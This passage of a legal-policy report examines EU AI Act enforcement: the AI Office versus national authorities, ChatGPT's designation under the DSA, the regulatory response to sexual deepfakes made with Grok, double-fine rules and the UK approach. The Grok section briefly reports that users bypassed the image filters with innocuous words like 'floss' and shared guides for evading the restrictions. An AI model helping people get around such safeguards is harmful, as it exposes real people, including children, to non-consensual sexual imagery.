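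The AI Act lacks one benefit of the GDPR, a single lead authority that must take responsibility. Under the GDPR, the applicant in Madrid may wait years, but she and the Spanish authority know who is supposed to investigate. Because market surveillance authorities check so few products, the bigger danger for an AI system on sale in 27 countries seems to be that each authority waits for another to act, not that all 27 investigate the same tool. When several authorities do act, a small vendor may have to answer similar questions from each of them.

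A lead authority can also build expertise that is hard to reproduce in every country. The Irish authority has 295 employees, almost seven times the 43 AI posts planned for Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, though the Irish staff cover all of data protection. Under the AI Act, authorities could get some of this benefit by investigating jointly and agreeing who does the technical work, but for most systems no one can require them to.

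Relying on one investigator is also risky, because the other authorities may inherit its mistakes. During the Irish inquiry into TikTok's data transfers, the company said it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025, after the Irish authority had sent its draft decision to the other authorities, TikTok told it that some of the data had been stored there. The other authorities had reviewed a draft based on the same wrong information, and the error came to light only because TikTok reported it. The Irish authority opened a second inquiry in July. A separate investigation in another country might have caught the error earlier, unless it also relied on TikTok's word.

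## Where national powers end and the Commission's AI Office begins

For some companies, the Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor under the AI Act, and if it does nothing, no national authority can open a case under that law. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus settled which cases belong to the AI Office alone. Before then, Article 75 gave the AI Office power over a system whose provider had also built the underlying model, but it did not expressly exclude national authorities.

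### What only the AI Office can enforce

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, though it is less clear whether those rules cover unreleased models. A national authority that finds a fault in a model cannot order the provider to fix it and must alert the AI Office instead. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the Act's scientific panel can also alert the Office, and that companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office about the model's provider.

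Article 75 also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It gives the Office the same role for any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

The European Union's official text lists four exceptions to the same-company rule, which leave the following to national authorities:

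- AI related to products that EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, lifts and machines
- high-risk AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic
- AI that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, insofar as Article 74(6) covers it
- high-risk AI for the administration of justice.

The unofficial copy of *Article 75* on artificialintelligenceact.eu leaves out the exception for critical infrastructure. Anyone relying on it might think the AI Office would supervise a model developer's system for controlling a power grid.

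The exception for police forces and banks has a drafting problem. Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so the exception, read literally, might not cover a police force's own system. The legislators presumably did not intend this, since they named the police. The exception also covers only systems that these bodies provide themselves. If a model developer sells a system to the police, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police.

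The Act lists AI that helps judges research and apply the law under the same point as AI intended to influence how people vote, but the exception for justice covers only the first. The AI Office would supervise a model developer that sold a system intended to influence votes.

None of the four exceptions applies to AI inside a very large platform. If an online marketplace of that size used a built-in AI system to decide which customers could borrow money, it seems the AI Office would supervise that system, even though a financial supervisor oversees credit scoring by banks.

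### Four uses of one model

Suppose an American company develops a general-purpose model and sells a chatbot based on it. Other organisations use the model or the chatbot in their own ways.

| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | The same company made the model and the system |
| A start-up's CV-screening tool built on the model | National authority for hiring | The start-up is a separate company |
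| A hospital device that uses the model | National authority for medical devices | EU safety law covers the device, even if the model's developer also makes it |
| The chatbot, when an employer uses it to screen staff | National authority for the employer, AI Office for the developer | The employer is a deployer outside the developer's group |

The AI Office supervises the model itself in all four cases.

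Which authority supervises the start-up depends on who owns it and where its tool runs. If the American company bought the start-up, supervision would move to the AI Office even if the tool's code stayed the same. It would also move if a very large platform built the tool into its service. Article 75 has no rule for an investigation that a national authority has already begun, so a takeover could cause the kind of dispute that arose in Italy when OpenAI gained an Irish establishment during the Garante's case.

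The employer's case is the hardest to classify. The developer may never have intended its chatbot for hiring. Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, a national authority could then demand technical documentation that the employer does not have, because only the developer knows how the chatbot works.

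Article 75(2) partly addresses this for general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. They must also inform the AI Board and the other countries' authorities.

### How a case reaches the AI Office

Suppose the American company, whose EU office is in Dublin, also sells call centres an assistant that infers employees' emotions from their voices. The Act bans this at work, and employees at a Finnish call centre complain. The Finnish authority can act against the call centre, because the ban covers use as well as sale and the call centre is a separate company. But the authority needs the AI Office to stop the sale of the assistant.

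The Finnish authority sends a request through Finland's single point of contact. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules the authority believes the company has broken and give well-founded reasons for that suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months it must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.

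In this case, the AI Office can take four months just to decide whether to act, and it has no deadline for the investigation that follows. That is a long time for a banned practice, since the whole imaginary product safety dispute took little more than three months.

A country without a contact point cannot use this procedure. Article 75a has a simpler one: a national authority with "reason to suspect" a breach can ask the AI Office to assess it. The request does not have to go through the contact point, but the AI Office has no deadline for answering. The Office can also act on its own initiative or after a complaint from a member of the public.

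### Inspections, bans and incident reports

If the AI Office takes up the case, it can demand information, order the company to explain its system and preserve data, and inspect its premises in the EU. It must send copies of its information requests to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, in this case Ireland, and must inform that authority before an inspection. The Finnish authority, which started the case, relies on the periodic updates that the AI Office must send to Finland's contact point.

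During an inspection, AI Office staff can enter offices, copy records, question employees and seal rooms, but they cannot use physical force. If the company resists, the Irish authority must help, and must ask for police assistance where appropriate. If Irish law requires a court's permission, the judge can check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the AI Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the Office's decision is lawful.

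The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. These penalties may matter more than the right to enter a building, since the engineers and records the Office needs may well be in the United States, where it has no right of entry.

Before the AI Office bans, restricts or withdraws the assistant in Finland, it must notify the Finnish authority. It must also consult national authorities "where appropriate". The Finnish authority can give its view but cannot block the decision. The AI Office may also close the case by making the company's promises binding, and can reopen it if the company breaks those promises or gave misleading information.

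The amendment also changed who receives reports of serious incidents. The provider of a high-risk system normally reports a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the Office instead, which must promptly inform the authority in the provider's home country. After an incident in Finland involving the American company, the Office would have to tell the Irish market surveillance authority, but Article 75 does not require it to tell the Finnish one. The Office would probably inform the Finnish authority anyway, but a legal duty to do so would be safer.

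### How national authorities get information about a model

An authority investigating the start-up's CV-screening tool may need information about the American model, such as how the developer tested it for bias. If the authority cannot get this information despite all appropriate efforts, and cannot finish its investigation without it, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The Office must supply the relevant information within 30 days.

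The 30-day deadline is one of the firmest in the Act's system of cooperation, but it applies only to investigations of high-risk systems, so it will be of little use before December 2027. The AI Office also decides which information is relevant, and a national authority that has never seen the developer's files will find it hard to argue that something is missing. If the Office does not already hold the information, it may struggle to get it from the developer in time.

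### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The DSA places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission supervises these services directly. On 31 August 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

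By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, children, mental health and fundamental rights, among other things. The Commission will supervise the company with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, according to the CADE Project's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*. OpenAI could face fines of up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

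The designation took a long time. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. The Commission then aimed to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The extra duties will begin about 15 months after OpenAI's announcement. Nobody disputed that the service was large enough, but it was harder to decide what kind of service it was.

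Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT was a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. The Commission also calls it a hybrid service, because it can search the web as well as generate answers. The Next Web reported one argument against calling it a platform. The law protects platforms from some liability for other people's content, so treating ChatGPT as a platform might have implied that its answers were somebody else's.

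ChatGPT's designation as a search engine leaves it unclear whether the DSA covers ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI's latest figure of 159.1 million users counts users of ChatGPT's search function, and that most people's experience of ChatGPT is different. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging service. A question about who is standing in a local election should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though it could influence the voter more.

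The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as one. If the Commission adopts that reading, most of the gap disappears. If it does not, harmful conversations will mainly fall under the AI Act, whose strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones. Tobias Mast, a legal scholar quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT*, considers the classification reasonable but says its effects will depend on how the Commission applies duties designed for other kinds of service.

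The designation does not change who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act. The AI Office was already responsible because OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* points out that companies that only use ChatGPT or build on OpenAI's models do not inherit ChatGPT's status under the DSA, although OpenAI may change their contracts. The employer and the start-up in the table keep their national supervisors.

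### Two laws inside one Commission

The Commission now enforces two laws against ChatGPT, and they use "systemic risk" differently. *AI Act and DSA*, a summary of a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, explains that the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities and how it spreads through other products, while the DSA covers risks at the platform level. A model could therefore pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still recommend unreliable news sites to millions of people before an election.

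Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus describes the Digital Services Act (DSA) process as the "first point of entry" for AI in very large platforms and search engines. In that process, the company assesses its risks, takes measures against them and pays for an independent audit. The Commission staff who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act, so it does not have to wait for the DSA process to finish.

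This order should save OpenAI from preparing two similar assessments at once. It could also cause delays inside the Commission, because the AI Office might wait for OpenAI's risk assessment while the DSA staff wait for the AI Office's opinion. Neither has a deadline for giving or requesting that opinion, but the Commission employs both and can tell one of them to start.

Sharing evidence is harder. Recital 32 allows the Commission to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a, which is binding, appears stricter. Information that the AI Office collects using its powers over AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", and the article does not mention consent.

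Suppose OpenAI's confidential risk assessment for the DSA contains signs that ChatGPT breaks the AI Act. If OpenAI refuses consent, the AI Office cannot use the document as evidence, even though other Commission staff have read it. It would have to find its own grounds for suspicion and request the information again under the AI Act. This protects companies from having information they provided for one purpose used for another, but it slows enforcement. The public versions of DSA risk assessments and audits reduce the problem.

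Outside researchers may also help. Once the extra duties apply, approved researchers can request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, and others can use data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The AI Act gives researchers no similar right, and market surveillance authorities check few products, so researchers working under the DSA could be the first to notice a breach of the AI Act.

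The two laws also overlap on fines. Under Recital 32, authorities should take into account any final fine that another authority has imposed on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

### The case for a single supervisor

In its recitals, the European Union justifies central supervision by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherence. The Commission already examines the model inside a chatbot. If 27 national authorities each examined the chatbot, the developer would have to explain the same technology to all of them, and they might reach different conclusions about a product that is nearly identical everywhere.

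Central supervision also avoids some of the delays in the other systems, because the AI Office can restrict a chatbot throughout the EU without waiting three months for other countries to object. A developer gains nothing by moving its headquarters from one member state to another. The AI Office can also make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of the investigation, and no small authority has to advance the money from its own budget.

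*Regulating AI Agents* notes that Brussels and the member states compete for the same few specialists. This shortage is another practical reason to concentrate them where the most complicated systems are, provided that the AI Office can hire enough of them.

This arrangement removes the backup that several regulators can provide. If the AI Office overlooks a fault in a model developer's chatbot, other authorities can ask it to look again, but they cannot take over the case against the developer under the AI Act. They can still use other laws and act against most companies that use the chatbot, but neither option helps much when the users are private individuals and the harm does not involve personal data.

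The AI Office is also less independent than the national authorities are supposed to be. It is part of the Commission, which promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The diesel affair suggested that a national regulator can be too gentle with a large local employer. The Commission could face similar pressure on a larger scale, and no other AI Act authority could act in its place.

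### What changed during the negotiations

National governments accepted central supervision but narrowed it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft that governments were due to discuss on 18 February, made exceptions to the same-company rule only for regulated products and critical infrastructure. The final law added exceptions for police, border authorities, financial institutions and the courts.

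Governments also wanted the law itself to set out the AI Office's powers, which the Commission had proposed to define later in an act of its own. The Council's draft listed the powers and their limits in new articles, most of which are in the final law. National authorities gained further rights after February. The final law says that the AI Office "shall" consult them where appropriate, while the draft said only that it "may". The draft's changes to Article 75 also lacked the request procedure with its four-month deadline.

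The draft does not show which governments asked for which changes, and some changes may have come from the European Parliament, which also negotiated the final text. But the pattern suggests that governments objected less to the Commission supervising chatbots than to losing oversight of sectors that already had strong national supervisors or involved state functions, such as policing and the courts.

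The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. The Board had argued in 2024 that sensitive uses such as policing and justice needed independent supervisors, and central supervision by the Commission fits poorly with that argument. The final law excludes most of those uses from the AI Office's supervision when the authorities build the systems themselves. It also leaves the European Data Protection Supervisor in charge of the AI that EU institutions use.

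The AI Office has sole competence only under the AI Act, so the Irish data protection authority remains OpenAI's lead authority under the GDPR. But if the AI Office finds evidence while investigating ChatGPT that OpenAI mishandled personal data, Article 75a appears to prevent the Irish authority from using it in a GDPR case. Article 77, which sets out how rights bodies obtain documents, suggests the Irish authority could use it, because the AI Office acts as the market surveillance authority for ChatGPT. The amendment does not specify which article prevails.

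A national authority has little recourse if the AI Office turns down its request. The Office must give reasons, but the AI Act provides no appeal to the AI Board or anyone else. The authority's government could try to challenge the refusal before the EU's courts. The case would be slow, and it would be hard to win because under Article 75a the AI Office "may", but need not, open an investigation when it suspects a breach.

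## One harm under several laws: sexual deepfakes made with Grok

Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. More than a dozen public authorities in Europe, North America and Asia responded, using privacy, online content, consumer protection and criminal laws. The case is a good test of Landau's idea that overlap works as insurance, because so many authorities could act on the same conduct.

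### What Grok did, and how often

xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, develops Grok. Since February 2026, xAI and its sister company X have both belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) distinguishes three ways of using Grok. Users can tag the @Grok account, which xAI operates, in a public thread on X, where everyone can see its reply. They can open a chat window that X provides on its platform. They can also use the standalone Grok app and website, which xAI runs.

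On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other users. The button took people to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and post the result on X. Users soon found that harmless-looking words such as "floss" got past the filters. Most of the abuse that caused the outcry happened publicly through the @Grok account.

Nobody knows exactly how many images Grok made. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, The New York Times, and the non-profits Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics each produced an estimate.

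| Source | Method | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | Counted the @Grok account's images for 24 hours | Early January | More than 6,000 sexualised images an hour |
| The New York Times | Estimated the sexualised share of about 4.4 million images | Late December to 8 January | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |
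| AI Forensics | Analysed more than 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | Over half showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The Center's estimate equals about 11,000 images an hour, nearly twice Oh's figure. The two estimates cover different days, and deciding what counts as "sexualised" requires judgement. The category includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so these totals are not counts of illegal images. The Center also didn't examine the users' requests and could not tell how many images showed a real person who had not consented. But the estimates rely on public posts, so they miss anything people made privately in the standalone app.

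The companies' own numbers are little help in measuring the harm. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but that figure depends on how often those users complained. xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images on the standalone service.

### Who investigated whom

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act to determine whether X had done enough to assess the risk of sexual deepfakes, stop them spreading and take them down quickly (Ofcom, 2026). Two weeks later, the European Commission opened its own case under the DSA, which requires X to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. The Commission is investigating whether X did so for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services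 Act*, 2026).

Data protection authorities then began investigating. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) is examining whether X and xAI used people's data lawfully and built safeguards into Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), X's lead authority, opened a large-scale inquiry. Italy's authority had already warned in January that sexual deepfakes could amount to serious GDPR violations and even crimes, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

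French prosecutors added the deepfakes to an existing criminal investigation into X. They also searched X's Paris offices, and Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok (European Business Magazine, *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*). In the United States, California's Department of Justice opened an investigation (Macfarlanes, *X marks the spot*), and other state and city governments went to court.

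| Authority | Law | Target | Opened in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Powers to block online services | Grok | 10–11 January | Both had lifted their blocks by early February |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X | 12 January | Open; narrowed in October |
| California | State law | xAI | 14 January | Ordered xAI to stop on 16 January; no outcome announced |
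| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal privacy law | X and xAI | 15 January | Found violations in June; still monitoring |
| French prosecutors | Criminal law | X | January, within an existing case | Searched X's offices in February; no outcome announced |
| European Commission | DSA | X | 26 January | Open |
| ICO | British data protection law | X and xAI | 3 February | No decision announced |
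| Data Protection Commission | GDPR | X | 16 February | No decision announced |
| Baltimore | City consumer protection law | xAI | March | Lawsuit; no outcome announced |
| Oregon and Virginia | State consumer protection laws | SpaceX | November | Lawsuits pending |

Ofcom had also been examining whether X kept children away from pornography. It discovered that some accounts could see age-restricted material without proving their age. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October, Ofcom set this part of the investigation aside without making a finding so that it could progress faster on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

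The two American states filed the newest cases. Both rely on consumer protection law (Chen 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). They allege that SpaceX misled people about Grok's safety and deliberately gave it weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The company replied that the people who made the images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its protections.

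X and xAI made a similar argument in Canada, saying that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The Canadian commissioner rejected this because the companies built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of their business. If European regulators take the same view, blaming users will not be a sufficient defence.

The table also shows a gap in the scrutiny of xAI's standalone Grok service, which has received much less attention in the EU than X has. The Commission and the Irish authority are investigating X, and their notices concern Grok as a part of X. Neither notice names xAI, even though the "Edit Image" button sent users to xAI's own website. In Britain, the ICO's investigation does include xAI, but Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on standalone Grok, because British online safety law covers only some chatbots.

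### What changed, and whether the images stopped

X and xAI say they became aware of the problem on 28 December and began looking for violating images that day. On 8 January, xAI blocked the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes and limited its image tools to paying users. On 14 January, it extended the block to the chat window inside X and the standalone service. The first technical measures came more than ten days after the companies say they learned of the problem, a delay the Canadian commissioner considered too long.

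It is hard to say which authority prompted these changes. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, and the ICO announced on 7 January that it had asked both companies for information. The Commission ordered X to preserve its data (Creatives Unite, *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok between the first change and the second. Public anger and the combined pressure probably mattered more than any single case. European regulators' formal investigations of Grok cannot explain the first change because they all opened after it, and only Ofcom's opened before the second. But French prosecutors were already investigating X, so their case may have added to the pressure.

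The changes made a large difference, at least in public. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of its sample from late December, but in about 10% by 13 and 14 January. In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The commissioner noted that X hadn't given the starting figure.

But the images did not stop. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users warned that the subjects did not consent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Labour MP Jess Asato sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfake images*. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that people were publicly sharing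 guides to getting around the restrictions. In a filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

Canada's privacy commissioner was the first privacy regulator in the table to publish findings, less than five months after opening its case. It found that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. It recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend the tool, but they accepted the other recommendations and promised quarterly reports and independent audits. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) cannot issue orders or fines, so the companies can keep the tool running. The regulators that can impose large fines are taking longer, partly because companies are more likely to challenge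 a fine in court.

Victims mostly depend on private lawsuits for compensation. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued xAI in June over fake images of her. She is asking for damages, an acknowledgment that what happened was illegal, and an order to prevent further violations.

### Shared evidence and duplicated work

Several regulators are asking X, in slightly different ways, whether it considered before launching these features how people might misuse Grok. The Commission wants a risk assessment under the DSA, Ofcom wants an assessment of illegal content, and the Irish authority wants a data protection impact assessment.

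Canada's privacy commissioner found that X had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model but did not update that assessment for its replacement, Grok Imagine, until March 2026, eight months after xAI introduced the new model. xAI never assessed the @Grok account separately, saying it was only another way to reach the same service. The commissioner disagreed because the account published its images to everyone in the thread. These findings are directly relevant to the Irish case, but the Irish authority would still have to establish the facts under its own law.

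There is little public evidence of regulators exchanging documents or test results. Ofcom and the ICO announced their next steps on the same day and say they are working closely together. The ICO is also in contact with regulators abroad. But Ofcom sent X its own legally binding requests for information. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also planned to test X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled. The Canadian commissioner relied on the companies' written answers and public sources. Regulators may have shared more in private, since the law limits what they can disclose about an open case.

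Some of this duplication is useful. The TikTok case showed what can happen when every regulator depends on what a company tells one of them, and Ofcom's own test lets it check X's account. It is less useful for five regulators to each ask X for the same assessments. If they requested documents jointly and then ran separate tests, they would save work without all depending on one source.

xAI's reports to child protection investigators are another weak point. The company sends tips about AI-generated abuse images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre says that almost all of them lack key information and that more than 90% are useless as a result, according to Harrison Dupré. Authorities can't solve this by sharing the reports with each other, because the necessary details were never included.

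### Why the AI Act needed a new ban

The AI Act was already in force in January 2026, but none of its rules clearly covered Grok's images. Its original bans on systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities fit this case poorly because the victims were not the people using Grok. Image generators are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duty to label deepfakes began only in August, and a label does little for someone whose fake nude picture is circulating at work. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already had to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August.

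The Digital Omnibus therefore added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The European Union explains in the recitals that a provider can break the ban in two ways:

- It offers a system that it intends for making such material.
- It offers a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, without reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this.

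Grok would fall under the second, since xAI says it never intended Grok to make these images. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. The provider must also respond when people find ways around them. A filter that users could bypass with a word like "floss" would have been hard to defend. xAI has since strengthened its safeguards, but in June the Canadian commissioner was still not convinced that they worked.

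The ban covers images of adults only if they are realistic and expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity. Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis, and most of those would remain outside the ban, however humiliating they were. Data protection law is broader, because a fake picture of an identifiable person can be personal data whatever the person is wearing. The Canadian commissioner reached that conclusion under Canadian law.

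A deployer breaks the ban if it uses an AI system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so criminal law, rather than the ban, applies to an ordinary X user who digitally undresses a classmate in a photo.

The AI Office enforces the ban against xAI, which made both the model and the chatbot. A small company that builds a "nudify" app on somebody else's model would normally answer to a national authority, if the country has given one the power to enforce the ban.

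### Did Europe lack rules or enforcement?

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether new legal provisions are the best way forward when the EU could enforce existing ones more vigorously. The DSA required X to identify and reduce the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. One of the reports also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

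The Commission could have asked about that omission before the scandal. It also works slowly. It opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company €120 million for breaking transparency rules. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, but the plan appears to concern the transparency case. Vergnolle adds that the American government is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less strictly, which a new ban would not change.

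In its recitals, the European Union argues the opposite, that the spread of these tools created an urgent need for an explicit ban and that companies needed clarity about their obligations. Under the DSA, a regulator has to judge whether a large platform managed its risks well, which is open to argument, while the ban lets it test whether a product's safeguards work. The ban also covers small nudify apps and xAI's standalone service, which the Commission had not designated as very large platforms. In mid-January, xAI said it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", which is some evidence that a clear prohibition can change a product faster than a general duty to manage risk.

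On balance, weak enforcement explains more of what went wrong on X than missing rules do, since the DSA and the GDPR already applied there. Missing rules matter more for the standalone service and for small apps. But the ban will not help much against Grok if the Commission enforces it as slowly as it has enforced the DSA.

### When a regulator must consult another

The Commission and the Irish authority could reach conflicting conclusions about the same images. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had barred Facebook from combining users' data from different services and websites without their consent. It treated Facebook's breach of the GDPR as part of its case that the company was abusing a dominant position. Meta objected that a competition authority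 had no power to interpret the GDPR.

The Court allowed the Bundeskartellamt to find a GDPR breach if its own case required one, but it had to cooperate with the data protection authorities:

- If a data protection authority or the Court had already ruled on the same or similar conduct, the Bundeskartellamt could not contradict that ruling. It could still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
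- If it was unsure what an earlier decision covered, or a data protection authority was still investigating, it had to consult that authority and might have to wait for its decision.
- If nobody was investigating, it still had to consult before finding a breach.
- The data protection authority had to answer within a reasonable time. If it did not answer or did not object, the Bundeskartellamt could go ahead.

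The judgment concerned a national authority, but it relied on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU's treaties. That duty also binds EU institutions, so the Commission should probably follow similar steps.

The Commission could argue that X mishandled Grok's risks because X had no lawful basis under the GDPR for altering people's photographs. The Irish authority is already examining that question, so the Commission would have to consult it and perhaps wait. If the Commission instead argues that X failed to limit the spread of illegal images, it needs no finding under the GDPR and can proceed alone. The second route looks faster, since large Irish inquiries have taken years.

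The last rule is a sensible protection against a waiting gap, because an authority that ignores a request cannot block the others. It works less well when the authority replies promptly but asks the other to wait, since the Court set no limit on the wait. The judgment does not bind Ofcom or the ICO, because Britain had left the EU before the Court gave it.

### When two fines are one too many

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from being tried or punished twice for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. The rule can apply to a regulator's fine if the fine is severe enough to count as criminal. In two judgments on 22 March 2022, the Court of Justice explained how the rule applies when several regulators act.

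Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over a discount scheme that it considered discriminatory. A court annulled that fine. Meanwhile, the Belgian competition authority had fined bpost €37.4 million over the same scheme as an abuse of its dominant position. In *bpost* (C-117/20), the EU Court of Justice held that a second case can be lawful if the two laws pursue different, complementary aims and the company could foresee that both might apply. The authorities must also coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty must be proportionate.

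*Nordzucker* (C-151/20) concerned a cartel of sugar producers. Germany's competition authority had already penalised the cartel when Austria's authority brought a case, based partly on a telephone call about the Austrian market. Both authorities were enforcing the same competition rules for the same purpose. The Court held that Austria could not punish the companies again if the German decision had penalised the cartel's effects in Austria, but could continue its case if that decision covered only the German market.

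The rule does not yet stop any of the EU cases about Grok, because it requires a final decision and no EU authority has announced one. The Commission's €120 million fine does not count because it concerned different conduct. If the Commission and the Irish authority both fine X, the *bpost* test would apply. The DSA deals with a platform's risks to society and the GDPR with people's control over their data, so their aims are probably different enough.

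Timing could cause more trouble. The two fines in *bpost* came about 17 months apart. If the Irish inquiry takes as long as the four large ones described earlier, it will end between October 2028 and September 2030. If the Commission decides in 2027, X could argue that the cases were too far apart. The two authorities can reduce this risk by sharing evidence now and taking the first fine into account when they set the second.

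*Nordzucker* matters more for a second data protection case. Once Ireland has made a final decision covering X's conduct throughout the EU, Italy could not fine X again under the GDPR for the same conduct. Italy might still be able to act against xAI over the standalone service, because xAI is a separate company and the facts are partly different. But X and xAI belong to the same group and might argue that they should count as one. A French prosecution of an individual executive would not normally punish the company twice, since the defendant would be a different person.

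Since 2 December, the new ban has made a third EU fine possible for future violations. The maximum fines are 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the DSA, 4% under the GDPR and 7% under the AI Act. In theory, a company that broke all three laws could owe 17%, but authorities would have to keep the total proportionate. The Charter does not limit penalties outside the EU, where Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the American states can bring their own claims.

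## The United Kingdom: existing regulators and a voluntary forum

Ofcom and the ICO could investigate X over the Grok images because Parliament had already given them power over online platforms and personal data. Britain has no general AI law, so most of its AI regulation relies on regulators' existing powers.

If an employer in Leeds uses the CV-screening tool, a rejected applicant can complain to the ICO about how her data was used and bring a discrimination claim before an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate. But no British authority can check the tool against a set of AI requirements. Market surveillance authorities in the EU will do this from December 2027.

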